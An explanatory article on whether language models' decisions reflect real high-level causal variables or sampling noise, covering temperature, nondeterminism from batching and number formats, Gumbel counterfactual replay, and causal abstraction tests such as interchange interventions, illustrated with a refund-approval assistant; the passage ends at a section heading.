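# Whether trained AI systems have high-level causal structure distinct from sampling noise

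## How a model produces a decision, and what the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and a random number is then usually used to pick one. Companies run these models to answer customers, write software and operate other programs, so much of the text amounts to decisions, such as whether to send a payment or delete a file. Someone explaining a particular decision can point either to a state inside the model that bears on the case, such as an internal record that the customer missed a deadline, or to the random number used to pick the text.

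People disagree about how much of a trained system's behavior is explained by high-level causes and how much by sampling noise. On one view, trained systems contain plans, represented facts and goals that explain what they do, much as a driver's belief about the traffic explains a detour. On another, the outputs are weighted random draws, and people make up such causes afterward to explain them. Neither view is clear until one knows exactly where randomness enters the process.

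### From text to a verdict

Software first cuts the input text into tokens, chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. A model's vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field. The model converts each token in the input into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and more than a hundred in some large ones. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, through a mechanism called attention, and then transforms the result with its own small network. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with every input. The weights, which are the numbers the layers multiply by, are set during training and then stay fixed.

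At the top of the stack, the list for the most recent token turns into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A higher logit means a likelier next token, but logits can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so a further formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the model's operator can choose.

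Take an assistant that handles refund requests for an online shop and must answer with one word, "approve" or "deny". Suppose that each word is a single token, that every other token has a logit low enough to ignore, and that for a certain request the logits are 2.0 for "approve" and 1.0 for "deny". At temperature 1 the sum is

P(approve) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73

and at temperature 0.5, which doubles both logits before the exponential,

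P(approve) = e^4.0 / (e^4.0 + e^2.0) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.39) ≈ 0.88.

With two options, only the gap between the logits matters, and the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T)). Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the chance of approval to about 62%. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes how the top token takes nearly all the probability as the temperature approaches zero. Always picking the top token is called greedy decoding, and with it the model approves this request every time.

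None of the steps so far is random. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the whole chain from tokens to probabilities as one function with fixed weights, so the same tokens give the same probabilities, apart from small rounding effects in the hardware. Randomness enters when the output is drawn from those probabilities. One simple way to do this is to pick a number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random, then output "approve" if it is below 0.73 and "deny" otherwise. The draw doesn't depend on the customer's message, so the message can affect the verdict only by changing the 0.73.

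Operators often filter the possible tokens before one is drawn. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines top-p sampling as drawing only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. In the refund case, "approve" has a 73% probability, so setting p to 0.7 removes every other token and makes "approve" certain, even though the network has not changed. A report that a model "does the same thing every time" may therefore reflect the filter rather than the network.

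Most answers are longer than one token, so the process repeats. The software appends each drawn token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer input. If the assistant writes a paragraph of reasoning before its verdict, every word of that paragraph was drawn and then became part of the input on which the verdict depends. An early chance event can therefore become a non-random cause of later output.

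The loop also makes any exact wording very improbable. As *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) sets out, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a 90% chance, has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Yet thousands of different wordings may all end in "approve", and their combined probability could still be close to one. An output's exact wording can therefore be almost pure accident even when the decision it expresses is almost fixed, so the level of description matters to the dispute.

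### Describing a machine by what it represents

An engineer could in principle explain an approval by listing the many billions of multiplications that led to it. The list would be correct, but the shop's manager would learn nothing from it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that a complete mathematical description of a model is useless, on its own, as an explanation of its behaviour in a specific context. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the related habit of answering questions about mechanism with "it only predicts the next token" or "it only multiplies matrices". Both remarks are true whether or not the model tracks the return deadline.

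A higher-level explanation describes a machine by what its states stand for and leaves out how it is built. For example, "the thermostat turned off the boiler because it registered the room as warm enough" holds whether the device contains a metal strip or a chip. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic case in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where a person playing against a chess computer wants to predict its next move. The player could in principle trace the physics of the machine from input to printed reply, but this would take far too long. The player could also work through the program instruction by instruction, but the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to follow in that way. The remaining method is to ask which move would be best, given the goal of checkmate and the position on the board, and it often succeeds when the other two are hopeless.

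Describing a chess player by its beliefs and goals rarely predicts a single move. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have anything to be said for them. It also notes that nobody can predict the exact words of a politician's speech, though one may be very sure which side the politician will take. Similarly, one may be able to predict the decision in the 200-token refund reply without predicting its exact wording.

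Dennett argues that high-level patterns are more than a convenience for people who can't do the physics. He takes up a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians predict human affairs particle by particle, down to every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. According to Dennett, they would still miss something objective if they failed to see that countless other finger movements, or another broker's voice, would have had the same effect on the market. The pattern holds across variation that "might as well be considered random". If he is right, low-level randomness is not an argument against the existence of a high-level pattern.

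But the method is uninformative if everything qualifies. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world. The description predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly but adds nothing, because everyone already knew that it would stay where it was. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that the higher-level description should also unite cases that no single lower-level mechanism unites. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and "it wants food" groups these cases together where a chemical description would not. By that standard the simple thermostat is a poor example, since one switch explains everything it does. A better example would be a refund model that reached the same internal state from a typed date, a scanned receipt and the phrase "I bought it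 last spring".

Dennett notes that digital computers suppress the small physical accidents in their parts unless an engineer builds in a radium "randomizer" or something similar. A language model's sampler is such an addition, though it usually gets its numbers from an algorithm instead of radium. Dennett mentions the randomizer only in a parenthesis, but language models normally run with one, unlike his chess machine.

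### What makes an explanation causal

A variable can predict an outcome without causing it. A falling barometer predicts a storm because both depend on air pressure, but forcing the needle down with a finger does not bring rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to introduce the idea of an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, cuts it off from its usual causes, and affects the outcome, if at all, only through that variable. X is a cause of Y if some such intervention on X would change Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the intervention as do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X has the value x. A storm is more likely given an observed low reading, but do(reading = low) leaves its probability unchanged.

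The requirement that an intervention affect the outcome only through the variable being tested rules out some apparent evidence of causation. If patients recover because of the attention they get when doctors hand out a drug, the drug did not cause the recovery. Likewise, if a researcher overwrites part of a network's activations and the verdict changes, the researcher may only have damaged the computation.

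In the refund case, suppose that a pattern of activations carries the high-level variable "the purchase falls inside the return window". Suppose also that a researcher flips the pattern to "outside", leaving the customer's message and everything else unchanged, and that the logits move from 2.0 to 0.5 for "approve" and from 1.0 to 2.5 for "deny". At temperature 1, the chance of approval drops from 73% to 12%. This 61-percentage-point drop is the variable's causal effect on approval for this request. Now suppose that another pattern tracks whether the customer apologises. Late customers apologise more, so this pattern predicts denials. If flipping it leaves the logits unchanged, it has no causal effect on the decision.

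Millière and Buckner describe the same distinction as one between information that a network carries and information that it uses. In their example, block letters are thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. On the accounts they draw on, a state represents something only if it carries information about it, influences behaviour in a way that fits the task, and can be wrong. A refund model would meet the last condition if its "inside the window" pattern activated for a purchase that was too old and caused the model to approve the request.

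Such interventions are practical because researchers can read and change every number in the network. In a standard example, they run a model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations, then run it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activations replaced by the stored ones. If the probability of "Paris" rises, that component holds information that helps produce the answer.

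### Three questions in one

The random draw is also a cause by the same test. When the chance of approval is 73%, drawing 0.5 gives "approve" and drawing 0.9 gives "deny", so changing the number changes the verdict. The high-level variable and the draw can both be causes of the same decision, so it is a false choice to ask whether the variable is a real cause or the decision is noise. The useful questions are about what the variable contributes, given that the draw contributes too. There are three such questions, and their answers can differ.

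The weakest is whether the variable changes the probabilities. A drop from 73% to 12% shows that it does, even though some requests inside the window fail and some outside it succeed. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* explains that smoking counts as a cause of lung cancer because it changes the chances of developing it, although many smokers never do and some non-smokers do. Millière and Buckner's definition of a cause counts a change in the probability distribution of the effect as a change in the effect. The objection that the model "could have answered otherwise" on another draw is therefore not evidence against causation in this sense.

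A harder test is whether the variable determines the outcome for most random draws. If the number drawn between 0 and 1 is below 0.12, the request is approved whichever way the researcher sets the variable, and if it is above 0.73, the request is denied either way. The decision depends on the return window only for the 61% of draws in between. With the variable left at "inside", 27 of every 100 identical requests are still denied, which a customer could fairly call luck. If the gap between the logits were 5 instead of 1, more than 99 in 100 would be approved.

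The decision depends on both the network and the sampler. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the approval rate from 73% to 88% without changing anything inside the model, so a claim that some state "determines" the output means little unless the temperature is known. Greedy decoding can also hide a real effect. An intervention that shrinks the logit gap from 1.0 to 0.5 lowers the chance of approval from 73% to 62% at temperature 1, but under greedy decoding the verdict is "approve" both before and after.

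The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates general causation (smoking causes cancer) from actual causation (Jill's smoking caused her cancer). This distinction matters when explaining a single approval by the assistant. In the set-up above, about one in six approvals inside the window came from a number below 0.12 and would have happened anyway. The variable made no difference in those runs, even though it matters in general.

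The last question is whether the variable would reappear if someone retrained the model. Training is partly random, so a second run on the same data ends with different weights. The new model might approve nearly the same requests while relying on the price of the item, or on some mixture that matches no concept a person would name. The explanation of the first model would still hold, since flipping the return-window pattern still changes that model's verdict, but it would apply only to that set of weights and not to what this kind of training produces in general. Conversely, every retrained copy could contain a variable that never shifts the odds by more than a few points.

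Each question needs its own evidence. Editing the activations of one model can show that a variable changes the output probabilities. Running the same request a thousand times shows how consistent the decision is, but not what causes it, since an assistant that approved every request would be just as consistent. Only a comparison of separately trained models can show whether the same variable develops in each of them.

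## Randomness while a model runs, and how to hold it fixed

To find out why a refund request ended in "deny", we would ideally run it again with one thing changed and everything else held fixed, including the randomness. Two kinds of randomness make this difficult. Sampling noise comes from drawing tokens at random, and greedy decoding removes it. Numerical nondeterminism remains even under greedy decoding, because rounding and the order of the arithmetic can cause differences between runs on the same input.

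### Why identical requests get different answers at temperature zero

Computers store a language model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. If a machine keeps three decimal digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4, the result depends on the order. Starting with 1000 + 4 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and the second 4 is lost the same way. Starting with 4 + 4 gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Real formats are binary and usually lose less, but the order still matters. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders. The true sum is zero, but the additions gave 102 different results, all very close to zero.

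Operators often run models in 16-bit formats to save memory, but these round numbers more coarsely than 32-bit formats. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which the 16-bit formats BF16 and FP16 both store as exactly 1. The 32-bit format FP32 stores it to within a ten-millionth.

Each logit is computed through a long series of sums, so its last digits depend on the order of addition. A common explanation for why that order changes between identical requests, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He argues that this explanation is mistaken for language models. The computation from tokens to logits normally contains no step whose result depends on which core finishes first, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on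 a GPU gives exactly the same product each time.

He attributes the randomness to the server's load instead. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on traffic. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, divide up the work to suit the batch size. When there are many requests, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. When there are few, this would leave cores idle, so several cores each add part of one request's numbers and the kernel combines the partial sums. The batch size therefore changes how the additions are grouped, as in (1000 + 4) + 4 and 1000 + (4 + 4). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) repeats this explanation and describes a fix built into SGLang, a program for serving models.

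So the logits for a refund request can shift slightly because other people are using the service. By the intervention test, another customer's message can even be a cause of this customer being refused, although it has no bearing on the case. This isn't strictly random, since the full list of requests determines everything the server will output. But the individual customer can't see the other requests, so the effect of the load looks random to them.

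Most of these shifts don't change the output, because greedy decoding picks a different token only if that token's logit becomes the highest. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. They varied the number format instead of the batch size, running the same models on the same prompts in BF16 and FP16. With TinyLlama, a small model of 1.1 billion weights, 59 of 100 school maths problems produced different outputs. At the step where the outputs split, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the two were exactly tied in BF16. Where the outputs agreed, the median gap at comparable steps was about 5.9. This gap predicted which outputs would split, whereas the size of the rounding error did not, because error had built up in the network's layers in every case.

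Du and colleagues put the typical disturbance of a logit at about 0.026. In the refund example, "approve" leads by 1.0, so a disturbance that small would not turn a greedy approval into a denial. It could still change which of two nearly tied words the model picks in its reasoning before the verdict, and the logits at later steps may then differ by far more than a rounding error.

Horace He's main experiment shows this happening. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this first split changed only the wording. With the standard kernels replaced by batch-invariant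 ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

A split can also change an answer from right to wrong. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long reasoning before it answers. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and its answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In FP32 both standard deviations were zero. In one example from their data, "know" was more likely than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%) but slightly less likely in another (46.64% to 46.65%).

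The 9-point figure should be read cautiously because the AIME set has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation for the same model was about 1 point. The average over many problems is therefore much steadier than the answer to any one of them, and a customer with one request may still get a different answer on another run.

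How much the format affects the result also depends on the task. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write short programs in both formats. The two outputs matched token for token on only 26.2% of the tasks, but on 97.6% both programs passed the tests or both failed. When the same model did school maths, the final answer was right in one format and wrong in the other on 19% of problems.

Researchers can remove this kind of randomness on machines they control, but doing so can slow the model down. In He's speed test, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits but doing the arithmetic in 32, which brings most of the spread close to zero. Neither method guarantees identical outputs across every pair of machines. Du and colleagues made repeated runs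 identical within BF16 and within FP16, but outputs still differed between the two formats.

### Writing the sampler as a separate noise term

Once the arithmetic is controlled, the sampler is the only remaining source of randomness. Reusing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, holds the sampler fixed when a run is repeated exactly. If something in the run changes, the probabilities change too, and it is less clear how the old draws should determine the output.

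A reformulation known as the Gumbel-max trick gives one answer. For each possible token, the software draws a separate random number U, adds it to the token's logit, and outputs the token with the highest total:

token = argmax over i of (zᵢ + Uᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and "argmax" means the token with the largest sum. At a temperature T other than 1, the software first divides the logits by T. The Uᵢ are drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance that U is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). Values around 0 or 1 are common, and large positive values are rare.

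This procedure picks each token with exactly the probability that the softmax gives it. Suppose token i has the total x. It wins if every other total is below x. Multiplying the probability density of that total by the chance that all the others are lower, and then adding up over all values of x, gives

P(token i wins) = ∫ e^(zᵢ − x) · exp(−e^(−x) Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)) dx = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

Nobody could therefore tell this sampler from any other correct one by its outputs alone. Its advantage is that the formula separates the network's contribution, the logits, from that of chance. Once U is fixed for every token at every step, the prompt determines the entire text.

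In the refund example, the logits are 2.0 for "approve" and 1.0 for "deny". In one run, the noise is 0.3 for "approve" and 1.6 for "deny", so the totals are 2.3 and 2.6 and the answer is "deny". If a researcher edits the model to raise the "approve" logit by 0.5 and keeps the noise the same, the totals become 2.8 and 2.6, so in this run the edit changes the answer to "approve".

The edit would change only some denials to approvals. Before the edit, a run ends in denial when the noise for "deny" exceeds the noise for "approve" by more than 1.0, which happens in 26.9% of runs. After the edit, the difference must be more than 1.5, which happens in 18.2% of runs. The 8.7% of runs in between, about 32% of the original denials, switch from "deny" to "approve". No approved run switches to denial.

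The same picture shows how rounding error and sampling noise interact. A rounding error of 0.026 in the gap between the logits can't change the greedy verdict here, but with sampling at temperature 1 it would change the verdict in about 1 run in 200, when the sampling noise brings the two totals almost level.

### Replaying a text after changing the model

Judea Pearl distinguishes counterfactual questions from questions about observation and intervention. One example is what would have happened in a particular run if the model had been different. Answering such a question requires the noise behind that run, which usually nobody has recorded.

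Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, work backwards from the text. The observed token must have had the highest total, and this rules out many values of the noise. One can't recover the actual values, but one can draw values from the distribution that remains. In the refund case, the steps after seeing "deny" are as follows:

1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log(e^2.0 + e^1.0) ≈ 2.31. Say it comes out as 2.6.
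2. Draw the total for "approve" from a Gumbel distribution shifted by its logit, 2.0, and cut off at 2.6, since "approve" lost. Say it comes out as 2.3.
3. Subtract the logits. This leaves noise of 1.6 for "deny" and 0.3 for "approve".

The researchers do this at every position in the text, then generate again with the changed model and the inferred noise. If they use the unchanged model instead, they get the original text exactly. Two ordinary runs of the same model would differ by chance alone, but here any difference between the original text and the replayed one comes from the change to the model.

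They used the method to measure how much editing a model, either GPT2-XL or LLaMA3-8b, alters text unrelated to the edit. One editing technique, MEMIT, rewrites a fact in the weights. They used it to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome or the home of koalas from Australia to New Zealand. Another, steering, shifts the activations while the model runs, here either towards truthful answers or from biographies of men towards biographies of women. They also compared plain LLaMA3-8b with the version its makers trained further to follow instructions. For each pair of models, they took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, let the original model continue each one for up to 25 tokens, and replayed the result with the changed model.

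An early version of the paper measured how much of the original sentence stayed the same before the first difference, and how similar the two texts were in meaning, as scored by a separate language model (the maximum score is 1).

| Change | Model | Typical share before the first difference | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louvre moved to Rome | GPT2-XL | about 50% | 0.986 |
| Koalas moved to New Zealand | GPT2-XL | about 50% | 0.976 |
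| Steering from male to female | GPT2-XL | about 30% | 0.863 |
| Steering from male to female | LLaMA3-8b | about 30% | 0.867 |
| Steering towards truthfulness | LLaMA3-8b | about 30% | 0.873 |
| Training to follow instructions | LLaMA3-8b | about 24% | 0.870 |

Even the narrowest edits changed sentences about unrelated matters. In one example, the koala edit changed a species' location from south-eastern Mexico to south-eastern Switzerland. But the figures in the third column probably make the side effects look larger than they are. Counting stops at the first changed token in a sentence, so if each token had only a 5% chance of changing, half of all texts would differ from the originals by the 14th token.

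The early version also describes a different way of inferring the noise. It draws the observed token's noise from the plain Gumbel distribution, as if the token had not needed unusually high noise to be chosen. In the refund example, this method would flip 64% of the denials instead of 32%. The current version uses the three steps above and measures edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other. The distance is 10–15% for the two factual edits. In the printed sample of five sentences for each of these edits, four are unchanged.

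The researchers also looked at text that the edits were meant to change. They had GPT2-XL write 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, then replayed them with the edited model. Only 54.6% of the new sentences put it in Rome (60% in the early version), and many changed in other ways too. Steering LLaMA3-8b from male to female had similar results in the early version. Of 500 biographies, 52.2% had only female pronouns after steering, and 23.2% kept the male ones. Steering also changed details other than pronouns. For example, a professor who had taught marketing, entrepreneurship and management now taught early childhood education and child development.

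This matters for any claim that a high-level variable such as "gender" causes some part of the output. The edit meant to change gender also changed the professor's field, either because the edit was imprecise or because the model itself links the two. Replaying the noise rules out chance as the explanation, but distinguishing between these two possibilities requires the formal tests of a higher-level model.

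### Replaying a text after changing a word

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use the same formula for a different purpose. They change a token in the model's output and leave the model unchanged. They don't need to infer the noise, because they run the sampler themselves and store the state of the random number generator at each step, which lets them regenerate the original values of U. They note that reusing the seed alone would not be enough, because the replay starts from an input with a different number of tokens.

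In their main example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure island and ends up alone and full of regret. They changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and generated the rest again. With fresh noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence was identical, but the one after it soon began to differ. Captain Maeve then wished for her lost love to return and got a happy ending. Because the noise was the same, the name change caused the different ending in this run. It would take many runs to show whether captains called Maeve do better on average.

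They then tested the method on 2,000 questions from real users, changing one random token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. For both models and across a range of temperatures, the text after the change was closer to the original when they reused the original noise than when they drew fresh noise. So when someone edits a word in an ordinary transcript and regenerates the rest, some of the difference comes from the new random draws.

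### Why "the same noise" is a modelling choice

The Gumbel formula is one of several ways to sample from the same probabilities, and different methods can lead to different conclusions about what would have happened. The simplest alternative is inverse transform sampling, which uses the single draw between 0 and 1 from the previous section and assigns each token a segment of that interval as long as its probability.

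If the assistant has a third option, "escalate", which passes the case to a human, the probabilities might be 50% for "approve", 30% for "deny" and 20% for "escalate". An edit that raises the logit of "approve" by about 0.4 would change them to 60%, 24% and 16%. What would have happened to the requests that ended in "deny" if the edit had been in place?

If the segments are ordered approve, deny, escalate, then "deny" covers the numbers from 0.50 to 0.80 before the edit and from 0.60 to 0.84 after it. The numbers from 0.50 to 0.60 now give "approve", so a third of the denials become approvals. If the order is approve, escalate, deny, then "deny" covers 0.70 to 1 before the edit and 0.76 to 1 after it, so a fifth of the denials become escalations and none become approvals. With Gumbel noise, a fifth of the denials become approvals and none become escalations, because the edit doesn't change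 the totals for "deny" and "escalate".

All three samplers have matching probabilities both before and after the edit, so no experiment that compares separate runs could tell them apart, however many runs it used. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and Ravfogel and colleagues and Chatzi and colleagues both acknowledge it. Interventions on the network determine how often each answer appears, but not which runs would have switched answers.

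Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel choice partly because, unlike inverse transform sampling, it doesn't depend on an arbitrary ordering of the vocabulary. They also cite its counterfactual stability, which means that a replay can switch from one token to another only if the edit made the new token more likely relative to the old one. The switch from "deny" to "escalate" above breaks this rule, since the edit didn't change the relative odds of those two tokens.

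Their more ambitious argument comes from the psychology of choice. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled a decision by giving each option a fixed value plus its own random disturbance and choosing the option with the highest total. In this model, if the disturbances are independent and all follow the same distribution, only Gumbel noise produces the softmax probabilities for more than two options. The researchers derive this from a theorem that John Yellott published in 1977. But the result supports using Gumbel noise only if one accepts Thurstone's model, and nothing about a language model requires that. The researchers acknowledge that they invoke his model mainly as a precedent, and that other samplers with counterfactual stability exist.

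The practical difference seems to be one of degree. When Chatzi and colleagues repeated their experiment with inverse transform sampling, the replayed texts were less like the originals than with Gumbel noise, but still more like them than texts with fresh noise. They also cite Haugh and Singal's argument that counterfactual stability isn't always appropriate and needs a justification specific to the subject.

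A further worry is that the noise is tied to tokens and positions, whose meaning or role an edit can change. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that replaying a text in this way always raises the probability of the token that originally appeared. In the two-option refund case, a fresh run of the edited model ends in denial 18% of the time, while a replay of a denied run does so 68% of the time. That persistence is reasonable if "deny" still means the same thing. But if the edit changes an earlier line from "Is the request in time?" to "Is the request too late?", the old noise still favours "yes", which now leads to the opposite decision. And if the new text is one word longer than the old, each later set of noise values applies to a different part of the sentence, and it is hard to say in what sense the randomness has been held fixed.

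If a company's server draws Gumbel noise and stores the random number generator's state, its code determines what would have happened in a given run, though the answer describes the network and sampler together. For a text from an unknown sampler, the answer depends partly on which sampler we assume.

Some conclusions hold for any sampler. In the two-option case, the edit raises approvals from 73.1% to 81.8% of runs. The extra 8.7 percentage points must come from runs that had ended in denial, so at least 32% of the denials must switch. The share could reach 100% if the sampler also turned some approvals into denials. It is exactly 32% under any sampler where making approval more likely never turns an approval into a denial.

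## Testing whether a network implements a higher-level causal model

Replaying a text with the same sampling noise can show that an edit to a network changed the output, but not that the edit acted only on a specific variable, such as "gender" or "the purchase falls inside the return window". To support that claim, a researcher can write the explanation as a separate causal model and check whether its predictions hold inside the network. The theory of causal abstraction defines what has to match between the causal model and the network.

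### Two models and a map between them

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. A neural network is already a causal model, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues explain in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Its variables are the activations, and its rules are the arithmetic of the layers.

Suppose a network reads three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then computes total = S + c. These two rules form a high-level model with only five variables (the three inputs, S and the total), while the network may have thousands of neurons.

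An alignment map connects the network to the high-level model. It assigns a group of neurons to each high-level variable, ignores the remaining neurons, and specifies which states of the group represent each value of the variable. If S is the sum a + b, a state represents S = 9 when it occurs on inputs where a + b = 9, such as (4, 5, 6) or (2, 7, 1). If the same state also occurs on an input where a + b = 10, the map gives it two values of S, and the hypothesis fails for that group of neurons.

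There are now two ways to work out what happens if someone sets S to 9. One is to put the neurons into a state that counts as S = 9, let the network finish, and translate the result with the map. The other is to translate the intervention first, setting S = 9 in the algorithm, and then run the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes give the same result for every intervention that the map can translate:

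τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, τ translates states and ω translates interventions.

Even a sensible-sounding variable can fail this condition. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives the example of total cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease. Some trials found that raising it increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have opposite effects on the heart, so the effect of raising it depends on which kind a diet raises.

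Some interventions on the detailed model have no high-level counterpart. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which 99 people vote and the high-level model records only the vote totals of three groups. Forcing one person's vote doesn't fix any group's total, so it corresponds to no intervention on the totals. Overwriting half of the neurons that carry S would be similar.

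### Swapping a state from one input to another

An interchange intervention sets neurons to values copied from a run on another input, as in the earlier example of France and Germany, because arbitrary values may damage the computation. To test the hypothesis about S, the researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6), then repeats the base run with the S neurons set to their values from the source run. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

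An answer of 12 does not show which sum the neurons carry. Each source number here exceeds the matching base number by 3, so the prediction would be the same if the neurons carried b + c or a + c. A second source input distinguishes these hypotheses.

| What the copied neurons carry | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (9, 5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
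| a + b | 12 | 17 |
| b + c | 12 | 8 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 16 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score is the rate at which the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs. Pairs of different inputs provide new information because they test combinations that no ordinary input produces, such as a = 1, b = 2 and S = 9.

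In a small network, one can check every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that reads two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm they compare it with has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. With three shapes and four positions there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs for each variable, and 531,441 for swapping both variables, each from its own source. The network and the algorithm give the same output in every case.

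Nobody can run every swap on a language model, so the score is an estimate from a sample of swaps. With 1,000 random pairs and a score of 86%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes "anytime-valid" evaluation for such claims, whose statistics remain sound even if the researcher decides when to stop while watching the results come in.

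Another limitation, noted in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), is that the score uses only the high-level algorithm's output under the intervention, not its variables, mechanisms or causal graph. Two algorithms that make the same predictions for all the tested swaps therefore get the same score, even if they work very differently inside.

### Finding a variable spread over many neurons

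So far, the S neurons have been a separate group that one can simply copy. But a network may spread S over neurons that also carry c. Suppose that two neurons hold

n₁ = 0.8S − 0.6c and n₂ = 0.6S + 0.8c.

On the base input (1, 2, 3), S and c are both 3, so the two neurons hold 0.6 and 4.2. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and c is 6, so they hold 3.6 and 10.2. Suppose the rest of the network recovers S and c from the two neurons and adds them. Copying only the first neuron's value from the source run into the base run then gives 6.6, copying only the second gives 14.4, and copying both gives 15. None of these equals 12, the sum of the source's S and the base's c, even though the network does compute S.

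The researcher can solve this by rotating the coordinates, since 0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂ equals S and −0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂ equals c. The researcher then replaces S with 9, leaves c at 3, and rotates back. This sets the neurons to 5.4 and 7.8, and the network outputs 12.

With real networks nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it as follows:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input and rotate both sets of activations.
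2. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back and finish the run.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation to make the prediction more probable.

The researcher repeats this over many pairs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing and improving causal abstractions, stresses that only the alignment changes while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. The researcher still has to choose k, the number of coordinates given to the variable. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies DAS to how models use pronouns, notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over k.

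### Price tags in Alpaca

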